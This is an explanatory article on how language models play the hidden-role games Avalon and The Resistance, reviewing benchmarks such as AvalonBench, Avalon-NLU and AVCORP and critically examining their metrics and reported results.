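# Avalon and The Resistance as tests of role concealment and role inference by language models

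## The game and who knows what in it

The Resistance, designed by Don Eskridge and released in 2010, is a party game for five to ten players in which a small team of saboteurs hides inside a larger group. His 2012 game Avalon moves it to the court of King Arthur and adds characters with private knowledge. In Avalon, the larger side is called Good and the smaller side Evil. The Evil players know each other, while most Good players know only their own role and have to work out whom to trust from talk, votes and results. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang et al., 2023) studies this class of games, in which an informed minority hides in an uninformed majority. Mafia, also known as Werewolf, belongs to the same class.

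Since 2023, researchers have had language models play the game. Early models played poorly. A model may lose track of who knows what, or it may track this well enough but still pick bad teams, cast revealing votes and disclose information it should have kept secret. Both failures lead to losses that look much the same, so much of the research tries to distinguish them.

### One round

In an example game with five players, Ada and Cleo are Servants, Good players with no special knowledge. Dan is Merlin, who is Good and knows which players are Evil. Ben and Eve are Evil. Ben is the Assassin, and Eve is a Minion, the basic Evil role. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) used this line-up for half of its 188 games between language models, and the other half had six to ten players.

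*The Resistance Rulebook* allows players to say anything at any time, including lies. But they may not show their card or describe what is printed on it, according to the rules answers in Dized's *The Resistance*.

Players take turns as leader, and the leader proposes a team for each quest (called a "mission" in the original game). With five players, the quests take teams of two, three, two, three and three. Say Ada leads a two-player quest and proposes herself and Ben. Ellawela's players hold their main discussion after the leader proposes a team, while those in *AVALONBENCH* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) hold it before.

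All players then vote openly and simultaneously on the proposed team. If a majority approves, the team goes on the quest. Otherwise, including in a tie, leadership passes to the next player, who proposes again. Here four players approve and only Dan rejects.

Ada and Ben now each play a card face down. Good players must play a success, while Evil players may play a success or a fail. Someone shuffles the cards before turning them over, so the players learn how many fails there were but not who played them. One fail is enough for the quest to fail, except that the fourth quest takes two in games with seven or more players. If one success and one fail come up, Ada knows that she played the success, so Ben must be Evil. Cleo can only conclude that at least one of the two is Evil. Dan learns nothing new about who is on which side.

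If Ben had played a success, nobody could have concluded anything for certain, because evil players often let an early quest pass to look trustworthy later. Human players call this trick the "sleeper agent".

### How each side wins

Evil wins the game if three quests fail. In the original rules, Evil also wins if the players reject five teams in a row. In the versions used by Ellawela and by Light and colleagues, the fifth team instead goes on the quest automatically after four rejections.

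Good needs three successful quests. Only two of the five quests take a team of two, so at least one success must come from a team of three. Five players can form ten such teams, and only one has no Evil player. Good must find that team or hope that any Evil player on the quest lets it succeed.

In The Resistance, the third successful mission ends the game. In Avalon, the Assassin, who has played like any other Evil player until then, guesses who Merlin is, and Evil wins if he is right. As Merlin, Dan therefore has to guide Ada and Cleo without steering them so well that Ben notices. Servants can help by pretending to know more than they do, in the hope that the Assassin picks one of them.

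Carminati and colleagues computed exactly how often Good wins when it plays as well as possible against an Evil side that knows Good's strategy and makes the best reply to it. With five players, Good wins 3 games in 10 without Merlin and 2 in 3 with him. Good cannot do better than 2 in 3, because an Assassin who guesses at random among the three Good players finds Merlin one time in three. Optimal Good play therefore wins the quests every time and leaves the Assassin no better option than a random guess.

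People should not expect to play like that, because the calculation lets players exchange private messages, whereas talk at an Avalon table is public, and because Carminati and colleagues expect the best strategies to look more like cryptographic protocols than conversation. The results still show that the bare rules heavily favour Evil and that one well-hidden informant is enough to reverse this advantage.

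### What each role knows

The table lists what players know after the opening, when everyone closes their eyes and certain roles look around or signal to one another. Percival and Morgana are optional and do not appear in the five-player example.

| Role | Side | Knows at the start | Has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | Good | Own role only | Who is Evil; who Merlin is |
| Merlin | Good | Which players are Evil | Which Evil player holds which role |
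| Percival | Good | Two players, one of them Merlin and the other Morgana | Which of the two is which |
| Assassin | Evil | Who the other Evil players are | Which Good player is Merlin |
| Morgana | Evil | Who the other Evil players are; looks like Merlin to Percival | Which Good player is Merlin |
| Minion | Evil | Who the other Evil players are | Which Good player is Merlin |

Merlin cannot see Mordred, one of the other Evil roles. Oberon, also Evil, does not know who his teammates are, and they do not know who he is. Carminati and colleagues report that adding Mordred to a five-player game with Merlin cuts Good's best possible win rate from about 67% to about 41%.

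The five-player example has 60 possible role assignments. Merlin can sit in any of five seats, the Assassin in any of the remaining four and the Minion in any of the remaining three, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60. The Servants take the last two seats. Each player can then rule out most of these assignments using their own card and private knowledge.

- Ada, a Servant, still faces 24. They fall into six possible Evil pairs, because any two of the other four players could be the Evil ones, and each pair allows four arrangements of the exact roles.
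- Ben, the Assassin, faces three. He knows that Eve is his Minion, and Merlin could be Ada, Cleo or Dan. Eve is in the same position.
- Dan, as Merlin, faces two, which differ only in whether Ben or Eve is the Assassin.

These counts determine the chance levels for many experiments. A Servant who guesses the Evil pair at random is right one time in six, or 16.7%, and an Assassin who guesses Merlin at random is right one time in three.

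They also make it possible to measure how much a player learns from a quest result. The failed quest reduces Ada's possible Evil pairs from six to three: Ben with Cleo, Ben with Dan, or Ben with Eve. Cleo, who is also a Servant, saw the same two cards, but she goes only from six pairs to five because she can rule out only Dan with Eve.

### Role beliefs, nested beliefs and what to do with them

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others. It helps to divide what Avalon requires of a player into three abilities, because a player can have one and lack another.

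Players form role beliefs, which are their own estimates of who holds which role. Ada can be certain that Ben is Evil, but most role beliefs are matters of degree, like the suspicion Cleo now has of both Ada and Ben.

Another is forming nested beliefs, which are estimates of what others believe, including what they believe about oneself. Dan, for example, was the only player to reject a team with an Evil player on it, and he did so before anybody had any evidence. Ben knows that he is Evil, so to him Dan's vote looks like something Merlin would do. Dan needed to foresee this before he voted. Light and colleagues give a similar case in which a player names both Evil players during the discussion and argues so accurately that the Assassin immediately and correctly picks that player as Merlin.

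Finally, a player has to choose moves and words based on these beliefs. Dan could have approved the team to hide his role, accepting that the quest would probably fail. Or he could have rejected it and offered a reason that any Servant might give. Which is better depends on how many quests Good can lose and still win the game, so Dan can't decide just by predicting how his vote will look.

The cause of a model's failure is rarely obvious. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows a language model playing Merlin that objects to a team by announcing that it is Merlin and that the team contains an Evil player. Its beliefs about roles were correct, since the rules supplied them. The remark alone does not show whether the model failed to consider what the Assassin would infer from it, or considered this and spoke anyway.

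Many papers describe these abilities as "first-order" and "second-order" theory of mind, but the numbering varies between papers. Wang and colleagues count guessing another player's role as first-order and working out how others see oneself as second-order. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) do the same in *MultiMind*, which studies a variant of Werewolf. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use first-order for what another player believes and second-order for what that player wants the listener to believe.

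Logicians tend to number orders of reasoning from zero. *Logic in the Lab* (Verbrugge, 2013) defines zero-order reasoning as reasoning about facts in the world, and each higher order models the one below. Ada's belief about Ben's role would then be zero-order, because his role is a fact about the game. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) instead uses order zero for a gullible agent who believes everyone, including liars. The terms "role belief" and "nested belief" avoid these conflicting uses of order numbers.

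Even when researchers agree on how to number layers of belief, the number can overstate a model's ability. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a question such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has four layers, but one event answers it if all four people saw the cake move and saw each other see it. They found that only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, a widely used set of test stories, needed a separate event for each layer. On questions written so that every layer mattered, four recent models averaged 73.5% at one layer and 20.0% at four.

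The same objection applies to Avalon. Votes and quest results are public, so a question about what Ben thinks Cleo concluded from a vote may be answerable from little more than the vote itself. Questions about nested beliefs become demanding when players have different private knowledge, above all Merlin and the Assassin.

### Language models in the seats

A language model only turns text into more text, so a program has to give it the state of the game and convert its reply into a move. A model run in this kind of loop is called a language-model agent. In Light and colleagues' version, the model receives the rules, its role and private knowledge, a summary of the game so far, the current discussion and a request for a decision. If it replies with a sentence saying it wants players 1, 3 and 4 on the team, a second call to a model converts that sentence into a list that the game software can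 read.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In these games, the other players normally see only the model's speech and moves, not its reasoning. In ReAct, a related prompting pattern, the model alternates written reasoning with actions, so the result of each action can inform the next piece of reasoning. Ellawela built agents this way, as did Light and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' recursive contemplation goes further by prompting the model to consider how the other players would see its draft speech before it speaks.

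Some researchers fill the remaining seats with rule-based bots, which choose their moves by fixed rules instead of using a language model, as Light and colleagues do in their test, AvalonBench. Others use self-play, in which the same model, or the same kind of agent, fills every seat. In Ellawela's games, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 plays both Good and Evil. In work on trained game programs, "self-play" usually also means that the program learns from the games it plays against itself.

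### Why researchers chose this game

In Avalon, the software deals the roles, so a researcher can check any guess about who is Evil against the truth at any point in the game. Ellawela gives this as a reason to use Avalon to measure how well agents detect deception. Ordinary conversation doesn't allow this kind of check, because often only the speaker knows whether a statement was a lie.

The game also leaves a public record of every proposal, vote and quest result. A researcher can compare what a player said with what that player did, or give the same record to a different model and ask what it concludes. Although the record is short, the game has too many possible situations for anyone to play it well by looking up the answer. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, calculated that five-player Avalon has at least 10<sup>56</sup> distinct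 situations from the players' points of view, more than the roughly 10<sup>47</sup> positions of chess.

What players say also matters, though how much is open to dispute. Saad and colleagues built 250 five-player games without Merlin or any other special role. The quest results alone were enough to identify both Evil players in only 12 games, while a model that also read the discussion, proposals and votes had named both by the end of 233. They attribute most of the difference to the dialogue. But language models wrote nearly all of that dialogue under instruction, using a list of tactics that included some only Evil players could use. Real players may leave fewer clues in what they say.

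Serrino and colleagues' own program, DeepRole, however, played well without sending or reading messages. It chose teams, votes and quest cards by calculation. Playing online with four humans, it won 60.0% of 80 games, whereas a human in a group of five humans won 48.1%. Proposals, votes and quest results evidently give a lot of information to a player who can interpret them. A language model that plays Avalon badly may therefore be missing information in the votes just as easily as in the conversation.

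## AvalonBench: a model against rule-based bots

In AvalonBench, one language model plays five-player Avalon with four rule-based bots. Light and colleagues built it in 2023 and presented it in *From Text to Tactic*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The benchmark includes the game software, a bot for each role and a language-model agent with its prompts. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. Both models are long obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest.

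The conclusion is less dated. Light and colleagues concluded that the models could deduce who was Evil but could not use this to make good decisions. If so, the models failed mainly at strategic play rather than at tracking roles. The paper's numbers support this less well than they first appear to.

### What the model reads before it moves

Every request to the model starts with the same two texts, a rules prompt and a role prompt. The rules prompt explains the quests, the votes and the four roles, and ends by telling players that they may claim anything and should rarely reveal who they are. The role prompt gives the model its seat number, role and side. Merlin and the Evil players also get a line listing who is on each side.

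In the discussion, the leader describes its intended team, the others comment in turn, and the leader speaks again at the end. The software joins these statements into a transcript, which the model reads before it votes, along with a summary of the game so far.

The model summarizes the game as it plays because GPT-3.5 could take in only a limited amount of text. Light and colleagues estimated that the discussion in one game could reach 5,000 words even if nobody spoke more than two sentences at a time. The model therefore updates its summary using the previous one, the record of the latest discussion and the quest result. These summaries can contain errors. In one published example, the model playing Merlin lists three Good players, calls Player 4 the Minion and says it still has to determine Player 1's role. Player 1 could only be the Assassin, and the prompt had already told Merlin who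 both Evil players were.

A second model call parses each prose answer into a move, and it made no mistakes in pilot runs. If it was as accurate in the real games, the bad moves came from the model's choices, not from parsing errors.

After four rejections in a row, the fifth team goes on the quest without a vote, which keeps games from dragging on. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025), which uses the same five seats, also approves the fifth team automatically. Under this rule, Good can reject four teams in a row without losing the game outright, but the fifth leader then picks the team alone.

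### Bots that only count fails

The bots use only the information that comes with their role and the number of fails on each quest. They ignore talk and votes, and they act as if everyone else did the same.

| Bot | Proposes | Approves | Plays on a quest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | A team with the best chance of having no Evil player | Only such teams | Success |
| Merlin | A team with no Evil player | Only such teams | Success |
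| Minion | Itself and random others | Any team with an Evil player, and no other | Fail, unless the Assassin is also on the team |
| Assassin | Itself and random others | Any team with an Evil player, and no other | Fail |

If Good wins three quests, the Assassin bot names one of the three Good players at random.

Only the Servant bot has to work anything out. It lists every possible Evil pair, treats them all as equally likely and crosses out those that the quest results contradict. Light and colleagues give an example in which Player 1 is Merlin, Players 3 and 4 are Servants, and Players 2 and 5 are Evil. Player 3 starts with six possible pairs. Players 1 and 2 go on the first quest, which receives one fail vote. At least one of them must therefore be Evil, so Player 3 rules out the pair of Players 4 and 5 and keeps the other five.

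The next quest takes three players. Each remaining pair leaves exactly one clean team:

| Evil pair | Still possible? | Clean team of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | 3, 4, 5 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | 2, 3, 5 |
| 1 and 5 | Yes | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 and 4 | Yes | 1, 3, 5 |
| 2 and 5 (the truth) | Yes | 1, 3, 4 |
| 4 and 5 | No | 1, 2, 3 |

Player 3 therefore approves any team that includes him, except the team of 1, 2 and 3. Each of the five teams he approves has a one-in-five chance of being clean. If a quest had succeeded, the bot would break the tie in favour of a team that contained the successful team or was contained in it.

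Continuing the example shows that Player 3 can reason without error and still lose. Suppose Players 2, 3 and 4 go on the next quest and one fail comes back again. Player 3 rules out Players 1 and 5 as the Evil pair, which leaves four possible pairs. The third quest takes two players, and Player 3 wants the partner who is most likely to be Good. Player 5 appears in only one of the four pairs, so he looks 75% likely to be Good, more than any other candidate. But Player 5 is Evil and fails the quest, so Good loses the game.

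Past votes would have shown that Player 5 was Evil. Player 5 approved the team of 2, 3 and 4 without being on it. A Servant bot never approves a three-player team that leaves it out, because only two of the other four players are Good, so the team must include an Evil player. Merlin would have rejected the team because Player 2 was Evil. Only an Evil bot could therefore have cast that vote. Light and colleagues withheld past votes from the language models as well as the bots to keep the comparison fair, but this removes some of the best evidence in the game.

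The voting rules also disadvantage Good. A team needs three of the five votes. Both Evil bots approve every team that includes an Evil player and reject all others, so a team with an Evil player needs only one Good vote, while an all-Good team needs all three. On the first quest, a Servant bot approves only pairs that include itself, so no pair with Merlin can win the vote (the pair in the example could have gone only as an automatic fifth team). Of the ten possible pairs, five can pass, and four of those include an Evil player.

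### One bot out, one model in

Light and colleagues ran 1,000 games played only by bots. Then they replaced one of the five bots, either a Servant or the Assassin, with a language model.

AvalonBench tested GPT-3.5 with and without discussion. The bots can't talk, so in games with discussion a language model spoke for each of them, using the same kind of prompt as the player under test. This didn't change how the bots played, since they still chose every team, vote and card by rule.

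With the model as a Servant, the results were:

| In the Servant's seat | Discussion | Good wins | Deduction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Not used | 38.2% | 71.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 11.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 22.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Yes | 13.3% | 68.0% |

Deduction accuracy is the share of players whose side the Servant identified correctly. With the model as the Assassin, Evil could win by quests or by finding Merlin:

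| In the Assassin's seat | Discussion | Evil wins | By failed quests | By naming Merlin | Correct guesses at Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Not used | 61.8% | 42.7% | 19.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 26.7% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 66.7% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Yes | 30.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The samples are small, with 30 games per setting for GPT-3.5 and ten for Llama 2, so the margins of error are wide. Some of the win rates also don't match these counts. No whole number of wins in 30 games gives 11.1% or 22.2%, though three and six wins in 27 games would, and ten games can't produce 13.3%. Some games may have been excluded from the win rates without mention.

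Good's win rates also understate how often it won the quests, because the bot Assassin guesses Merlin's identity at random, which caps those rates at about 66.7%. With bots in every seat, Good won three quests in 57.3% of games and survived the guess in two thirds of those, for a win rate of 38.2%. By the same arithmetic, a Good side that included GPT-3.5 won the quests in roughly 17% of games without discussion and 33% with it, still a large drop from 57.3% for replacing one player in five.

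The voting rules explain how a single Servant could do so much damage. The two Evil bots vote as a block, so any team with an Evil player passes if the model approves it, and any all-Good team is voted down if the model rejects it. A model that went along with most proposals would lose many games even if it had a fair idea of who was Evil.

### How the Assassin won

As Assassin, GPT-3.5 won 66.7% of its games with discussion and the bot won 61.8%, but they won in different ways. The bot won most of its games by failing quests. GPT-3.5 never won by failing quests in the games with discussion, so every game went to the final guess, and it named Merlin correctly in 20 of 30.

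The set-up may explain part of the trouble with quests. When both Evil players are on a quest, the Minion bot plays a success and leaves the sabotage to the Assassin. GPT-3.5 was not told this, and if it also played a success to look trustworthy, the quest succeeded with two Evil players on it. Its votes mattered too, since a first-quest team of one Servant and one Evil player needs both Evil votes to pass. The rules prompt is unlikely to have helped, because it describes the Minion's job as failing three quests and the Assassin's job as killing Merlin.

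Without discussion, GPT-3.5 correctly identified Merlin in two of the 24 games that reached the final guess. Random guesses among the three Good players would have been right in about eight. The prompt let it pick any player from 0 to 4 and didn't remind it that it could rule out itself and its partner, but even random guesses among all five players would have been right about five times. With discussion, GPT-3.5 was right twice as often as chance.

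The model's success hardly counts as role identification. It could see the discussion, in which a language model spoke for Merlin, but not the Merlin bot's votes, which give him away. In published discussions, Merlin's speaker says things like "As Merlin, I can provide valuable insight", or has its role printed in brackets after its name. Light and colleagues also suspected this problem, and attributed the high success rate to players revealing their identities when they talk.

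### Did GPT-3.5 know who was Evil?

The evidence that GPT-3.5 is good at deduction comes from one comparison. With discussion, GPT-3.5 as a Servant scored 76.0% for deduction, slightly above the bot's 71.8%, yet Good won far fewer games with the model than with the bot. If the model deduced roles at least as well as the bot and still lost more often, its decisions must have been at fault.

To get the deduction score, Light and colleagues asked the model to rate how likely each player was to be Good, from 0 to 1. They counted 0.5 or more as "Good" and anything lower as "Evil", then compared the results with the players' true sides. The prompt allowed the model to answer 0.5 if it was unsure. A model that answers 0.5 for every player because it is unsure therefore gets the same score as one that rates every player Good.

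Whether that score is high depends on which players the metric covers. Three of the five players are Good, so calling everyone Good earns 60% if all five are included. If the metric leaves out the model's own role and the model is a Servant, the same answer earns 50%, because two of the other four players are Good. The paper describes the score as covering "the other players", but the prompt covers all players, and the sample answer includes the model's own seat.

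Assuming one set of answers per game, the published percentages show that the metric counts all five players, so every player gets an easy point for knowing its own side. Judging five players in each of 30 games gives 150 judgments, and GPT-3.5's 60.7% and 76.0% correspond to 91 and 114 correct answers. Llama 2's 68.0% corresponds to 34 out of 50. If the metric counted only four players per game, there would be 120 judgments for GPT-3.5 and 40 for Llama 2, and no whole number of correct answers would give any of those three percentages.

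Without discussion, GPT-3.5 got 91 judgments right, one more than it would have got by calling everyone Good, so it had learned almost nothing from the quest results. The bot had the same kind of evidence and scored 71.8% by ruling out possible Evil pairs. Light and colleagues attribute the model's poor results without discussion to trouble with the rules and with simple decisions, but the deduction score points to an earlier problem. GPT-3.5 failed to track roles, and a player that cannot infer anything from a failed quest has no basis for voting well.

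Because of the scale, some of the model's role beliefs may also have been better than its score. In the sample answer, the model gives three players 0.95 and two players 0.50. The game has two Evil players, so this looks very much like suspicion of that pair, but the metric counts all five players as predicted Good.

With discussion, GPT-3.5 does score higher. If we assume that players always got their own side right, GPT-3.5 labelled about 70% of the other four players correctly and the bot about 65%, while a player who called them all Good would have got about 50% right. This gives some support to Light and colleagues' interpretation, though there are three reasons for caution.

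A side that loses more quests sees more fails, and fails reveal Evil players. GPT-3.5 therefore had more evidence in the games it played badly than the bot had in its better games. The model was also asked for probabilities when it received a quest's result, after it had already voted on the team, so a correct answer may reflect something it learned too late to use in that vote. Getting most players right is not enough to choose a team of three with no Evil players, because that requires knowing who both Evil players are. A Servant who correctly suspects one of them and trusts the other scores 80%, but will still approve a team that includes the second.

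The model also did not have to use its beliefs when it voted. It gave its probabilities and voted on the team in separate requests, and the voting prompt did not include the probabilities. A cleaner test would have fed the model's probabilities into the Servant bot's voting rule. If Good's win rate had then risen to the bot's level, the problem would have been the model's decisions.

The transcripts still contain clear examples of bad decisions. A Servant leading a quest chose a team so that "both Good and Evil players are represented", which it thought would allow a fair evaluation, even though the rules prompt had just explained that a single fail vote usually makes a quest fail. Better beliefs about roles would not help a player who wants an Evil player on the team. The model could, however, act on what it knew when a player confessed. In another game, a leader announced that he was a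 Minion and wanted the quest to fail, and the Servants and Merlin voted against his team.

### "Do not pretend to be other roles"

Light and colleagues found that Evil players often revealed themselves despite an instruction in the prompt not to. That instruction comes at the end of the rules, but the role prompt right after it includes another instruction for each player, "do not pretend to be other roles throughout the game."

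The role prompt's instruction not to pose as another role rules out most of what an Evil player needs to do. A Minion and Merlin both have to pass for Servants, and a Servant may want to look like Merlin. Light and colleagues probably added the line to keep the model from confusing its seat with another player's, but in three published discussions Player 0's statement still starts with "Player 1:". A model that says "as a Minion" in public is following the role prompt and ignoring the advice in the rules prompt. These games therefore can't show whether it would have lied well under consistent instructions.

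The discussion format adds to the problem. The model could reason in writing before choosing a move, but everything it wrote during discussion went into the shared record. One Assassin told the other players that he "must be careful not to reveal my true identity as the Assassin," which would have been sensible as a private thought.

Not every slip comes from the prompt. Another Assassin praised Player 1 for loyalty "to the cause of Evil" and proposed a team with him, although Player 1 was a Servant and the Assassin's prompt listed him as Good. An instruction to be honest can explain why the Assassin spoke openly about Evil, but not why he mistook a Good player for an Evil one.

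This affects the deduction scores too. In the games with discussion, the model under test listened to speakers who had the same role prompt. The rise from 60.7% to 76.0% may be due more to how readily those speakers revealed their roles than to the listener's skill. The model learned almost nothing from quest results, so most of its correct role beliefs probably came from statements that a competent Evil player would not have made.

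Light and colleagues also ran 60 games with GPT-3.5 in every seat. Evil won 83.3% of them, 48.3% by failing three quests and 35.0% by naming Merlin. Good won the quests in 31 games, but Evil then named Merlin in 21 of those, about two thirds, much as in the games against bots. Evil won almost half the games by failing quests, whereas the GPT-3.5 Assassin never won that way against Good bots when there was discussion. The bots' limited method of crossing out pairs seems to have protected Good better than conversation did.

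### Newer models

Light and colleagues later posted results from a run on updated code on the project's website. GPT-3.5-turbo won 15% of its games and scored 54% for deduction. The much stronger GPT-4-turbo did almost no better, winning 20% and scoring 55%. Each figure comes from about 20 games. The results list the model's seat, Player 0, but not its role. If it was a Servant, as the deduction score suggests, both models did slightly worse than a player who calls everyone Good. That would be hard to reconcile with the claim that models deduce well and fail only to act on what they deduce.

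No one appears to have published results against these bots for any model after GPT-4-turbo. The closest match is *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested several models from early 2026 in games with the same five roles. As Servants, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 won 47.4% of its games, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 40.9% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 36.4%. All of them played against GPT-5.4, so these figures aren't comparable with the bot's 38.2%. A GPT-5.4 Assassin need not guess at random, so the two-thirds limit on Good's wins no longer applies. Wu and colleagues also measured only who won, not what the players believed.

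Small models have been tested on role identification alone, without playing the game. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, gave several of them partial records of Avalon games and asked which side each player was on. Early in training, four models from the Qwen and GLM families answered correctly about 55% to 65% of the time. If these games had the usual three Good players and two Evil ones, a model would again score roughly the same by calling every player Good.

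## Inferring roles and beliefs from a record of play

In AvalonBench, GPT-3.5 had to judge games that its own votes and statements had helped shape. A reading test avoids this problem by giving a model the record of a game it didn't play, stopping at some point and asking for each player's role. Every model gets the same evidence, and a bad vote can't affect the next question, so any failure comes from how the model tracks roles.

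### Human games, read by the models of 2023

*Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) builds a test like this from 20 games between people. In each six-player game, Merlin, Percival and two Servants played against Morgana and the Assassin. The 30 participants took turns typing messages on a purpose-built website, so the dataset, Avalon-NLU, contains everything they said to one another about the game. It has 2,384 messages, and games lasted 72 minutes on average.

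Good won three quests in 16 of the 20 games these people played. The Assassin then named Merlin correctly in nine of those 16 games (56%), while a random pick among the four Good players would be right 25% of the time.

The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2 13B, all long out of date. They read six of the games as outside observers and labelled each player as Good, Evil or Merlin. This is harder for an observer than for a player, because the observer has no card. Six players can hold these roles in 360 ways, and a Servant can rule out all but 120 of them by looking at his own card.

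Stepputtis and colleagues gave the models either the chat alone, the "state" alone (the proposed teams, votes and quest results written out as sentences), or both. The models received either the full record so far or one round at a time. In the round-by-round version, a model carried forward only its own list of labels from the previous round.

They scored the labels with F1, which combines precision (P, the share of players labelled Evil who are Evil) and recall (R, the share of Evil players whom the model labelled Evil). F1 is 2PR/(P + R). If a model labels three players Evil, and they are the game's two Evil players and one Good player, its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8. The table gives GPT-4's scores for each label.

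| GPT-4 read | Context | Good | Evil | Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Full | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Chat | By round | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| State | Full | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| State | By round | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Both | Full | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Both | By round | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Random labels | | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Human readers | Full | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

The human readers were people who had not played in those games and who worked from the same kind of record.

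The scores for Good are barely informative. Merlin has his own label, so three of the six players count as Good, and a reader who calls everyone Good gets a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. GPT-4 beat that F1 in only one version, by 0.01. The scores for Evil are more useful. With the full chat and game state, GPT-4 reached 0.58, well above random labels and well below the human readers' 0.72.

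GPT-4 identified Evil players almost entirely from the chat. It did no better than random labelling when given only votes, teams and quest results, and adding this record to the chat raised its score only from 0.55 to 0.58. GPT-3.5 had the same trouble in AvalonBench when players did not talk, although DeepRole's results show that votes, teams and quest results are enough to play well.

The prompt made this harder by telling the models to answer without explaining. Working out what a failed quest implies takes several steps, so the scores show only how well the models did without writing those steps down.

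Reading one round at a time cut the text to about a third, but GPT-4 usually found fewer Evil players that way. A list of labels doesn't record why the model suspected someone, so an early mistake is hard to correct in later rounds. The scores for Merlin vary much more, from 0.05 to 0.36. The six test games contain only six Merlins, so GPT-4 beating the human readers in one of six versions means little.

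In a second task, the models were told who the two Evil players were and had to find Merlin, as the Assassin does. Stepputtis and colleagues report that GPT-3.5, after training on the other 14 games, outperformed GPT-4 and humans, but this holds only if a model gets credit for naming Merlin at any point in the game. By that measure, GPT-3.5 succeeded in all six games when it read them round by round, while random guessing scores 0.60. Its final guess, the only one that counts in Avalon, was right in one game out of six, while the human players were right in three. The paper's random baseline is also one in six, although a random guesser who knows who the Evil players are should be right one time in four.

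GPT-4 did better on a set of Werewolf games, with an F1 of 0.66 for the Evil side. Stepputtis and colleagues suggest that the Avalon games were harder because they were longer, averaging about 2,800 tokens (word fragments) compared with 1,800 for Werewolf. The two games also differ in their roles and in what players can prove, which may matter as much as length.

### AVCORP's written games

Six games are too few to rank models. AVCORP, which Saad and colleagues released in November 2026, has 250 games, but they were generated rather than played. A program deals the roles, fixes in advance which quests will fail, and then chooses the teams and votes by formula. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write a version of the discussion, and a third model picks the better one.

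The model under test reads each game from the perspective of the Investigator, one of the three Good players. After each quest, the other four players each make one short statement. The Investigator then has to explain each player's behaviour twice, once assuming the player is Good and once assuming the player is Evil, rate its suspicion of them from "minimal" to "extreme", and note what they believe. It also has to say what any strongly suspected players want others to believe. The answer ends with a public statement and a list of suspects.

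In one sample, a two-player quest has just failed. A Good player accuses one of the Evil players, who calmly defends himself, while the other Evil player says he would be a good next leader. The Investigator strongly suspects the accused player and infers that he is counting on the ambiguity to delay any firm accusation. This inference is a nested belief because it concerns what the suspect thinks the other players will conclude.

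The corpus includes a reference answer for every round, which GPT-5.4 wrote without seeing the true roles. These answers name the right pair in 38.4% of games after the first quest, 60.0% after the second and 93.2% by the end of the game. The last figure is somewhat inflated because it is the score for the better of two attempts. GPT-5.4 wrote one answer with ReAct and one with recursive contemplation each time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose between them. When both answers met all the quality criteria, which happened 79.1% of the time, the judge could see the true roles and had instructions to prefer the answer closer to them. Two people who did not know the roles made the same choice as the judge in 77 and 78 of 79 such cases, so seeing the roles may not have changed the judge's choices much.

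### How much the quests give away

The Investigator, like any Servant, would name the Evil pair 16.7% of the time by guessing. A reader who understands the rules should beat that without reading the discussion. In one game, the Investigator and Player 4 go on the first quest and it fails, so Player 4 is Evil. The second quest, with Players 2, 3 and 5, also fails. This means at least one of them is Evil, but the Investigator already knew that because Player 4 must have a partner. Three pairs remain, so a guess among them is right one time in three.

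Saad and colleagues did this count for every game. In the 238 games that quest results don't settle, a random choice among the remaining pairs would be right 28.9% of the time on average. Across all 250 games, the average is about 32%. This is a better baseline than 16.7% because a model could reach it by elimination alone.

The quest results exclude nobody in 44 games, yet the reference answers name both Evil players in 39 of them. In those 39 games, the dialogue, rather than sabotage, probably did much to reveal the Evil players, because most of the 37 tactics assigned to speakers were open to only one side. For instance, only Good could use "evidence sharing", and only Evil could use "misframing". By Saad and colleagues' counts, about 80% of Evil statements and 91% of Good ones used a tactic unavailable to the other side. A person playing Evil, by contrast, would spend much of the game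 sharing evidence like everyone else.

The votes also reveal roles. Under the published formula, a Good player who is not on the team votes against it only if its members have attracted enough suspicion, which can't happen before the third quest. An Evil player who is not on the team votes against it one time in five if it has no Evil member. In games built by this formula, every vote against a team on the first two quests therefore comes from an Evil player. On the second quest, which takes three players, such a vote exposes both Evil players, since everyone on the team must be Good. People don't vote like this. In the five-player example, Dan's lone rejection came from Merlin, who is Good.

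A model could learn this quirk from training on hundreds of AVCORP games, but it cannot know about it when reading its first. Rerunning the test without the dialogue would show how much of the evidence comes from what the players say.

### Scores on 25 held-out games

Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 225 of the games and kept 25 for testing. They first trained it to imitate the reference answers, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and training favoured the ones that scored best.

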